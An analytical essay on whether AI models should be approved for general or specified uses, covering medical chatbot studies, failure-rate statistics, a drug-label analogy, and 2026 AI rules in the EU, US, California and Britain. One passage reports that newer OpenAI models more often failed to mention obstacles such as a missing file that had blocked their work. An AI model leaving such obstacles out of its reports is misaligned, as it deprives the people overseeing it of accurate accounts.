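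Wang and colleagues mostly want regulators to focus on uses and consequences. They would allow rules about a model's technical properties only when the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. Rules about uses must also be impractical for that risk, and the technical rule must do more good than harm. Help with a biological weapon could well meet these conditions, unlike a badly drafted letter. Their position therefore leaves room for a general test of a few extreme dangers alongside separate tests for ordinary uses.

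The same complaint about general tests is stronger in a military setting. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West object to using general-purpose models in defence because they did well on general benchmarks. The paper comes from the AI Now Institute, a research group that is critical of the AI industry. Military engineers traditionally verify that a system meets its safety specification, and validate that it does its job in the place where soldiers will use it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that engineers can do neither until someone has specified the job. A model's score on puzzles, for example, doesn't show how well it will identify a target.

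As one example, they report that Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that such models were poor at Arabic. A mistranslation can feed into other systems that recommend targets, where the error can grow. An evaluation would miss this problem if it tested the model only in English or tested translation separately from targeting. They also worry that a military model built on a commercial one inherits its security weaknesses, because the two are not properly separated.

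Khlaaf and Myers West's point about fitness for a purpose still holds, although their doubts about many claims of AI capability look dated after Astra's attack on Zero Energy. A model that can find a new way into a hardened network may still misunderstand a dialect. Capability tests check for dangerous abilities, and a high score is not evidence that a system is dependable, which is what a commander needs to know.

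They also want a numerical threshold for minimum dependability, set through public deliberation and not by developers. Safety engineers already use such thresholds. At the lowest of the four safety integrity levels, a protective function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed. The Kenyan clinicians' check failed 59% of the times it was needed. The comparison is rough, since engineers devised the levels for equipment and not for people, but it shows how large an assumption it may be to count a human check as protection when approving a system.

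### Same model, different setting

The best evidence that the setting matters comes from a randomised study of medical self-assessment. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in Britain. Each read a description of a medical problem and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

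When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

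In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of what the model needed. When the models did mention a relevant condition, users often left it out of their final answers. In one extreme case, two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

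Bean and colleagues also tried two tests without human users that might have predicted these failures. In the first, models sometimes scored over 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which their human users had scored below 20%. In the second, a language model played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real users, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. Specifying a use is therefore not enough if testers then simulate the users.

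The data are from August to October 2024, and all three models are well behind current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether their users will. Users might well do better with current models, but only repeating the study with real people would show whether they do. The study's comparison remains useful because the researchers kept the models and the medical problems the same and changed only who described the problem.

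More recent tests still give cause for worry. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), a *Nature Medicine* paper from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, reports a test of a health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers presented 60 cases written by clinicians in 16 variations each. The product underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect typical use, because ChatGPT Health can ask follow-up questions over several turns and the researchers had asked for a single recommendation from a single prompt.

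OpenAI's point that a result from one setting does not transfer to another is fair, and it also supports approving specified uses. If it is right, good results from a single prompt don't transfer either. No one can assume that conversation helps, either. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that models did worse when they had to gather information over several turns, and that much of their apparent accuracy came from having answer options to choose from. On a set of 60 cases without answer options, models averaged 27% and physicians 48%. The models included GPT-4o, so these scores don't show how well current frontier models would do, but they suggest that a developer that relies on follow-up questions should test them.

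A chatbot's business model can also affect its advice. In *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, Shryock (2026) reports a controlled test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled advertisement for a drug raised the share of responses that chose that drug from 35% to 47.6%. If a company added advertising to a medical chatbot after testing it, patients could get different drug recommendations even though the model's weights had not changed.

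Sometimes a few lines of instructions are enough to change how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions. A company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 Astra won't have that protection unless it writes similar instructions. An approval for Codex with its instructions would make this clear, whereas a single verdict on the model would be too strict for Codex or too lenient for an agent without such instructions.

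Even when a model behaves in exactly the same way, its risk can depend on who is asking. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 in 10,000 queries were of this kind, so a harmful answer would come up roughly once in 90,000 queries. If a charity put the same model on a crisis line where one message in ten was such a request, and the refusal rate stayed the same, a harmful answer would come up about once in 450 messages. The risk per message would be 200 times higher with the same benchmark score. The charity can do this calculation, but a developer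 can't do it for a customer it knows nothing about.

### A narrow label on a powerful model

A developer can also use a specified use as an excuse not to test for other dangers. Suppose the developer of Heron 2 published its weights with a label reading "for drafting hospital letters", together with excellent results from the hospital. Every statement in the release could be true, but the label would draw attention to a use that was unlikely to cause a disaster, and readers still wouldn't know whether the model could help a criminal break into a bank.

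For this reason, an approval for a named use still needs evidence about what happens outside that use. In McDermid and colleagues' distinction, the hospital's tests are downstream and the bank is an upstream problem. How much upstream testing the hospital's approval needs depends on what users can reach. A doctor who can only submit a record and receive a letter has little access to the model's other abilities. Someone with the weights has access to all of them, so the developer would have to test for the worst Heron 2 could do, regardless of the use on the label.

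A label can also cover more uses than the evidence supports. Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work at the company Atman Labs, examined studies that others had cited as proof that medical AI was ready for the clinic. In one, a system called AMIE took histories from 100 urgent-care patients. Staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and a physician supervised every conversation. In another, an autonomous primary-care system agreed with clinicians' diagnoses in 96.3% of the encounters where its confidence passed a set threshold, and in 87.0% of the rest.

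Both studies could support a conditional approval if the conditions matched how the researchers chose their patients. AMIE's results support using it under supervision to take histories from patients whom staff have already screened, but not to decide who needs an ambulance. The primary-care system might be acceptable if a clinician took every case below the threshold. A label that said only "for primary care" would specify a use, but that use would be broader than what the researchers tested.

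Changing the label later should also bring new obligations. Wang and colleagues note that under the European Union's AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of a deployed system can take on the legal duties of a provider. In the hospital's case, adding a dosing tool to the letter software should at least require a new risk assessment, even if the weights are the same and the doctors consider it a small improvement.

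## When does a conditional approval leave less risk than a general one?

Some people will use an approved model outside its conditions, so whether a conditional approval is safer than a general one depends on how often they do so and how much harm results. The calculation below compares the two using invented figures for Heron 2.

### What 3,000 clean tests support

Suppose Heron 2 drafts 3,000 discharge letters and testers find no dangerous mistake in any of them. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is π, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − π)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

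(1 − π)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives π ≈ 0.1%

If the true rate were higher than 0.1%, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for side effects that don't appear in a small trial. Drug safety specialists often use a shortcut, the "rule of 3", which divides 3 by the number of patients to get an upper limit on the rate. By that rule, 500 letters with no failures support an upper limit of only 0.6%, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 tests with no failures.

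The trials have to be independent. If the testers had used 30 patient records and run each one 100 times, and the model always did the same thing with the same record, they would have only 30 independent trials and a bound of nearly 10%.

The letters also have to resemble the ones Heron 2 will write later. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate that covers only inputs from a declared domain. A public authority declares the domain and sets the highest acceptable failure rate within it. Testers then sample inputs from the domain, vary each one slightly (by adding glare to a camera image, for example) and record the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. They use the spread of these scores to estimate how often a variation would cause a mistake, then average the estimates and add a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the result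 is no higher than the acceptable rate. The developer has to test again after any material update.

This is a conditional approval in mathematical form, but the method has serious limits. It leaves out deliberate attacks and assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which they often don't when a language model is tested on typing errors. Levy and Perl's worked example, a car's emergency braking system, illustrates the method without measurements and uses aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. With their margin, showing a failure rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ sampled images, even if the system never failed.

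A study from OpenAI gives some evidence of how much the choice of inputs matters. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a newer model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations and counted the bad replies. They then compared these forecasts with the rates in real use after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, though one was 21 times too low. The average error was a factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with an older public collection. The sample left out enterprise customers, the API and Codex, so even the better forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's business.

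A bound on known failures also gives little information about new kinds of failure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next session will contain a type of failure that testers haven't yet seen. Their method keeps a score that rises after each session without a new type and falls after each session with one. Testers can stop once the score is high enough to conclude that new types have become rare. Li and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 categories. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%. About 3,000 tests can thus support a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate if none of them fails, but only a much weaker bound on new types of failure when a system fails in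 many ways.

Li and colleagues' approach works only if the test tasks come from the same distribution as later use, or differ from it in a known way so that testers can reweight the results. A hospital can supply a sample of such tasks for discharge letters. Nobody can draw a sample for "any use whatever", so a general approval has to rely on the search for a worst case.

### How much does out-of-scope use add?

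Let q be the share of uses that fall outside the conditions, r_in the risk per use inside them, and r_out the risk per use outside. Then

average risk = (1 − q) × r_in + q × r_out

Levy and Perl use a sum of the same form to divide a car's total risk among conditions such as glare and a scratched lens. If r_in for Heron 2 is 1 in 100,000, the average risk compares with r_in as follows:

| r_out | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
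|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 times | 1.1 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 times | 2 times | 11 times |
| 1 in 100 | 2 times | 11 times | 101 times |

In the middle row, 99% of uses comply, but the other 1% doubles the risk. The hospital's tests would not show this, because they measure only r_in.

In a similar case, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller Duract only for treatments of up to 10 days because it knew that long-term use might harm the liver. Doctors were still free to prescribe it for longer, as CBS News' *Popular Painkiller Recalled* explains. After 11 months and about 2.5 million prescriptions, four patients had died and eight had needed liver transplants. De Vane (1998), a medical director at the manufacturer, Wyeth-Ayerst, wrote to doctors that all but one of these 12 patients had taken Duract for more than 10 days. According to San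 Jose Mercury News' *Painkiller Taken Off The Market* (1998), he also said that 15% of prescriptions were for more than 10 days.

By these figures, q was 15%, r_out was about 1 in 34,000 and r_in was about 1 in 2.1 million. Long treatment was therefore about 60 times as dangerous, and the average risk was about ten times what it would have been if everyone had followed the label. The estimate of r_in is very rough because it depends on one patient, who already had serious liver disease. But the FDA seems to have judged both risks correctly and underestimated q.

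The company and the FDA strengthened the label's warnings in February 1998. Long prescriptions and liver cases then became less common but didn't stop. In June the company withdrew the drug for everyone, including patients who would have kept to the conditions, although it still believed that short treatments were safe and effective.

A similar q can also do fairly little harm. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (2016) followed 46,021 patients in Quebec and looked at prescriptions for unapproved uses of many drugs. These made up 11.8% of prescriptions, according to Pharmacy Magazine's *Off-label drug use increases adverse reaction risk*, which is almost as high a share as with Duract. But r_out was much closer to r_in, as patients had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months on these prescriptions and 12.5 on the rest. The overall rate was 13.2, only about 6%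 above the rate for approved uses.

### When one breach is enough

Averages are less useful when a single event, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights, can cause most of the damage. Suppose the developer of Heron 2 gives copies to 1,000 vetted recipients, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of a serious breach. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring that below 1%, the developer could cut the number of recipients to ten or reduce each recipient's risk to 1 in 100,000.

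Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the general version of this formula to queries, each of which has its own probability p of producing a harmful answer:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

An evaluation typically uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that happens on average once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1 million conversations, but a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10 million real ones.

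Jones and colleagues also found that much of the risk often comes from a few queries with the highest p. They used this to forecast the worst query among 90,000 from a sample of 900, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the tested ones, so they do not cover attackers who adapt. Risk could also be concentrated in a few recipients. One careless company with a 10% chance of a breach adds about as much risk as a hundred ordinary recipients, so finding that company may reduce risk more than adding a rule for everyone.

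The 63% also depends on the breaches being independent. Suppose every recipient stores Heron 2 behind the same security software, and a thief can get in only through a flaw in that software. Then either all 1,000 copies are exposed or none are, and the chance of at least one breach is just 0.1%. The expected number of breaches is still one, because there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing every copy at once. If the first stolen copy does all the damage, the shared software lowers the risk. But if every breach adds harm, as when each recipient loses its own patients' records, the average harm is the same and the worst case is far worse. Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. If half of each recipient's risk came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the chance of at least one breach would be about 39%.

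Correlated failures also make a good record less reassuring. A year without a breach at 1,000 recipients is a lot of evidence if the recipients are independent, but if they all rely on the same safeguard, it is mostly one year of evidence about that safeguard.

### The price of judging by the worst use

For the same model, a conditional approval leaves a lower average risk than a general one whenever its conditions reduce the share of more dangerous uses. Suppose 30% of Heron 2's uses would be more dangerous ones without conditions and 10% with them, and r_out is 1 in 1,000. The conditions would reduce the average risk from about 31 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000, even though they wouldn't prevent all of the more dangerous uses.

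But an approver who applied general approval strictly would not release this model without conditions. Suppose society will tolerate a risk of 2 in 100,000 per use. For general approval, a model must meet that limit even in its worst use, and Heron 2's r_out is 50 times the limit. A conditional approval would be acceptable as long as q stayed at or below about 1%. If q turned out to be 10%, people would face more than five times the tolerable risk. Conditional approval can therefore leave more risk than a strict general rule, because it allows the release of models that the general rule would reject. The FDA similarly approved the drug Duract despite the known danger of long-term use.

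Refusing to approve a model also means losing its benefits. Anthropic reports that before release, its latest Fable and Mythos model helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. If Anthropic had to approve or reject the underlying model for all uses, based on the worst thing anyone could do with it, the company would probably reject it, and the vetted organisations that use Mythos would lose access along with criminals.

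Narrow conditions can also exclude valuable uses. *Off-Label Promotion, On-Target Sales* gives the example of misoprostol, which the US had approved only for preventing ulcers. Doctors used it widely in obstetrics, with support from more than 200 studies. Such cases are a reason to add uses to an approval as evidence comes in, but not to ignore the approval's limits. The same article reports that 73% of off-label prescriptions in a 2001 sample had little or no scientific support.

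American chemicals regulators face a similar choice. Under a 2024 rule, the Environmental Protection Agency had to examine every use of a chemical and make one finding about the chemical as a whole. It later proposed separate findings for each use, with discretion to leave some uses out, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*. The agency argued that this would let it concentrate on the riskiest uses. Leaving uses out would save time, but the agency would have no estimate of r_out for them.

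### Finding out what q is

The choice between the two approvals depends on r_out, on q and on whether the harm can be undone. Testers can estimate r_out by trying dangerous uses, but they can't estimate q this way because they choose the inputs themselves. Estimating q requires observing how many real users keep to the conditions.

An approver can get that experience without waiting for injuries. Duract had about 34,000 long prescriptions for each liver case among long-term users, so pharmacy records could have shown a high q early on. If an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen Heron 2 sessions and finds none outside the conditions, the formula for clean tests gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on q. With r_out at 1 in 1,000, out-of-scope use would then add at most about 10% to the risk.

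Software can do some of this counting. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) derives a system's operational design domain from recorded data and tests whether a new input is inside it. The method suits conditions that instruments can measure, such as an aircraft's altitude. A user's purpose is harder to measure, and people who deliberately break the conditions will try to hide theirs. An audit is therefore likely to underestimate q for the most dangerous uses.

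If the harm is reversible, the approver can start with a cautious guess at q, check it against the records, and tighten or withdraw the approval if q is too high. If the harm is irreversible and large in scale, correction may come too late. The approver should then assume a high q and begin with very few recipients, or require that even the worst use be tolerable, which is the standard for general approval.

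## What do current AI rules and releases approve?

As of December 2026, developers don't need any authority's approval to release a general-purpose model in the European Union, the United States or Britain. The EU has rules for the most capable models and separate rules for risky uses. The US government tests models for hacking ability if their developers volunteer them, and Britain mostly leaves AI to the regulators of the fields where it is used. The companies that sell powerful models set the most detailed limits on who may use them.

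### The European Union judges the model and the use

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a model's provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Providers have extra duties if their general-purpose model has "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others. The provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

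These duties apply whatever use the provider intends for the model, so in this respect the EU has accepted the argument for judging models in general. Companies that publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, but a regulator can check it before anyone has tested the model. Booz Allen's ranking suggests that cheap software could make a model just under the threshold as dangerous as one above it. The Commission could then designate the model, but only after someone had noticed the danger.

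The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, as SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* notes, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Commission doesn't certify models before release, so the developer of Heron 2 can release the model after doing its own evaluation, without waiting for the Commission to agree with the result.

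Under the Act's rules for uses, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its intended purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and marking exams. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use" given in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider must manage risks both in that use and in "reasonably foreseeable misuse", arrange for human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself.

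The result is close to a conditional approval. It covers a system for a stated purpose, customers must follow the instructions, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The requirement to consider foreseeable misuse is valuable because it makes the provider look at uses outside the conditions, which the hospital tests in the previous section left out. A provider should foresee that tired staff will accept recommendations without reading them. It is less clear how much a provider must do about a user who hides what they are doing.

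Suppose a recruitment agency takes the Heron 2 chatbot, which its developer sells as a general assistant, and sets it up to rank job applicants. The agency hasn't changed the model's weights, but it has changed the system's purpose to one on the list, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. Heron 2's developer must give the agency the information and technical help it needs, unless the developer has clearly ruled out turning the chatbot into a high-risk system.

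That exception is sensible if the developer really doesn't want its product used this way. But it also gives every developer a reason to put such a sentence in its terms. The agency would then have all the duties but less information, though the developer of a general-purpose model must still give some documentation to companies that build on it.

Changing the model itself can also make a company a provider. The Commission suggested in its July 2025 guidelines that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. If Heron 2 took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, someone could use almost 10²⁵ more to modify it without becoming its provider. Training away the model's refusals would take a tiny fraction of that. The guidelines keep small companies that make harmless adjustments from becoming providers, but the amount of computing in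 a modification doesn't reliably indicate how much more dangerous it makes the model.

The agency has some time to prepare because the EU's 2026 amendments postponed the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU is already enforcing its rules about models, but most of its rules about uses have yet to take effect.

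The EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever the supplier is. This exclusion depends on use. If a company sells the same system to a bank and a defence ministry, the Act still applies to the bank's copy, and it would apply to the ministry's too if officials started using it for civilian work. The Act therefore requires no assessment for exclusively military use, which may be the most dangerous setting for a system.

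### Washington tests for hacking, in secret

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is narrower. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". It also required officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could submit models.

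The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), expects that the assessments may build on the work of CAISI, whose voluntary agreements also cover biological and chemical weapons. The order's threshold covers only cyberattacks. According to The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT*, a White House official described tests of whether models can find vulnerabilities and penetrate outside networks.

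The order lets a developer ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", and they can choose those partners together. The order also directs officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

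The NSA judges the model, and a finding of danger mainly affects who gets it first. The government and selected defenders can start looking for flaws before criminals can use the same model. This is a reasonable plan for abilities that help both attackers and defenders, but the order sets no minimum time between release to the partners and release to everyone else. A rural hospital might receive a covered model only a few days before attackers do, with too little time to repair anything.

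The order also bars the use of its provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. If the NSA's director concluded that Heron 2 could break into most American hospitals, he couldn't use the order to delay its release. Collin Hogue-Spears, of the software security company Black Duck, told SecureWorld that a voluntary scheme was "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress." Trump also told prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, so American policy does address misuse, but only after it has happened.

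A White House official said the framework for testing AI models was ready by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials still hadn't published it when CBS News later reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

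Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could train models on them, which was OpenAI's worry about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, and attackers could learn from them. It is less clear why the public can't know how the process works. Without at least the threshold and the verdict, a bank that wants to buy a tested model can't tell what the government examined or what it concluded. The tests may still be useful to the government and the developer, but nobody else can rely on them as an approval.

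Participation is also uneven. In June, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for review and that the White House was urging Meta to do the same. A developer that expects a bad result can choose not to submit its model, though it would face some political pressure.

### California holds developers to their own rules

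California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on public disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind it as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have stricter duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they test for and address catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. This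 threshold for harm is far lower than the one in OpenAI's framework, but developers still choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

A developer that releases a new model must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain to what extent outside evaluators took part. They also have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

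SB 53 makes a developer's conditions of use public but doesn't require them to be adequate. The developer of Heron 2 could write that the model is for "any lawful purpose" and have no further restrictions to report. That wouldn't mean California had approved the choice, since the state would have had no power to refuse it.

The law is stronger when a developer has made a specific promise. A large developer has to follow its published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If OpenAI's framework requires certain safeguards before it releases a Critical model, releasing one without them would violate the law. OpenAI can still rewrite the framework, as it said in August it was doing, provided it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder for a company to weaken its commitments quietly, but it can still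 weaken them if it is willing to defend the change in public.

The penalty is also small: $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, while the EU could fine a company of that size about 3%. California probably gets more from the publicity than from the fines, because journalists, customers and rival researchers can check a published report and may notice a missing test before the attorney general does.

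### Britain can test a model but cannot stop it

Britain has one of the best public bodies for testing AI but hardly any accompanying law. In a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, said the government wanted the "vast majority" of AI systems regulated "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under this approach, the regulators responsible for each field deal with the AI used in it.

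Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting, post and online safety, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom's powers over AI were "at the deployment and use-case level". Computer Weekly adds that Ofcom, the data protection regulator and the equality regulator cannot refuse new AI products or approve them in advance. They therefore can't approve a model either in general or for specified uses, but they can act if someone uses Heron 2 to break an existing rule in their field.

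*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the same committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that nobody coordinates these regulators and that developers are too free to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. Those businesses often know less about the risks. A small recruitment agency can test how Heron 2 ranks its own applicants, but it is unlikely to find out why the model ranks one group above another, let alone fix it.

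On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed going much further. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British AI safety, several of which concern approval before release.

Britain does not require developers to produce safety evidence before release. AISI can ask for a model, but it depends on voluntary cooperation, which the committee says doesn't guarantee access. The law also doesn't provide for independent checks of a company's safety claims. AISI's five-month effort to build Zero Energy shows what public testers can achieve when companies cooperate, but a company with something to hide has the least reason to cooperate.

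The committee also found that Britain lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment. If AISI thinks Heron 2 is dangerous and the developer thinks it is safe, the developer decides whether to release it. AISI isn't a regulator, and the committee wants decisions about acceptable risk to rest with a government that answers to Parliament. I find that division of work persuasive because testers can estimate how likely an attack is but have no special authority to decide how much risk a hospital's patients should bear.

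The committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap. It notes that Chinese developers in particular are publishing more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, told the Doha Forum in December, "Released models cannot be recalled," according to Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*. This also limits the European Commission's power to order a recall. A provider can switch off a hosted model, but it can't retrieve a file from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it, so the power to stop an open-weight model is useful mainly before release.

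In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, proposed a regulator that could compel access for testing, make public release subject to legally binding conditions, and intervene when harm appears, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the blogger oliritchie proposes keeping regulation at the point of use and adding mandatory tests of the most powerful models before deployment.

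The government has accepted some of the reasoning but not the legislation. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles, one of which was that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively. He also asked developers to concentrate models "in the hands of good actors", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). This amounts to a call for conditions on users, although he didn't explain who would decide which actors are good.

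Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that American and Chinese companies develop the leading models, so a British law would do little to restrain them and might leave Britain without technology it needs for its defence. The government hopes instead to agree common safeguards during its G20 presidency in 2027, though Burnham has not ruled out acting sooner.

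Reynolds has a point about hosted models. If AISI could block Heron 2 in Britain, the developer might launch elsewhere first, leaving British companies to defend themselves with an older model while criminals abroad could use the new one against them. But his argument is weaker if developers had to submit models for testing and AISI couldn't block their release. Leading developers already give AISI early access, so this duty would add little to what they already do, and it would also cover companies that now refuse. A developer would also have little reason to leave the British market over a test it was already taking.

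Neither side has a strong argument about open-weight models. A British law couldn't easily stop British users from downloading a file from a foreign website, so Reynolds's fear of losing access mostly doesn't apply. For the same reason, the law would give Britain little protection from a foreign developer that ignored it. An international agreement would help more, if governments were willing to enforce it on developers in their own countries.

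### Companies set the strictest conditions

Developers already decide who may use their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, after the model found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to a group of large technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, and only so that they could find and repair flaws first.

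By November, Anthropic was relying on Fable's safeguards to offer a later model to everyone as Claude Fable 5.2. It limited direct access to the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted users. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 could help people make known weapons helps explain this limit.

Between April and November, Anthropic came to rely less on choosing its users and more on filtering their requests. Many more people benefit from this, but a failure of the safeguards would also be more serious, because anyone with an account could use a jailbreak that works on Fable until Anthropic fixes it. Only people inside a few dozen organisations could have tried a way to misuse Mythos Preview.

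OpenAI sets different access conditions within one product family. It rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, so ordinary users get the model only with strengthened cyber safeguards, while defenders get wider access through Daybreak Blue. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is also rated Critical and is generally available with cyber safeguards.

All of these releases are conditional approvals in practice, because each depends on particular users, safeguards and hosted access. They are also more precise than anything a government has issued. A company can close an account within minutes and compare a customer's requests over several weeks, which no British regulator could do.

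But the company that sets the conditions also earns money when it relaxes them. It writes the test, grades it, decides how to act on the results and judges whether its own safeguards have failed. SB 53 and EU rules give outsiders some power over this process, and AISI's tests give them some independent evidence. The company can still give a new class of customers access without outside approval.

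The table shows who could enforce each set of conditions in December 2026.

| Regime | Object judged | Conditions attached | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk | The model, whatever its use | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security; no list of permitted uses | The European Commission, through fines and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall |
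| EU, high-risk systems | A system for its intended purpose | Instructions, human oversight and a new assessment after substantial changes; duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly national authorities, once the duties apply |
| White House framework | The model's hacking ability | Early access for the government and trusted partners, if the developer agrees | Nobody; participation is voluntary |
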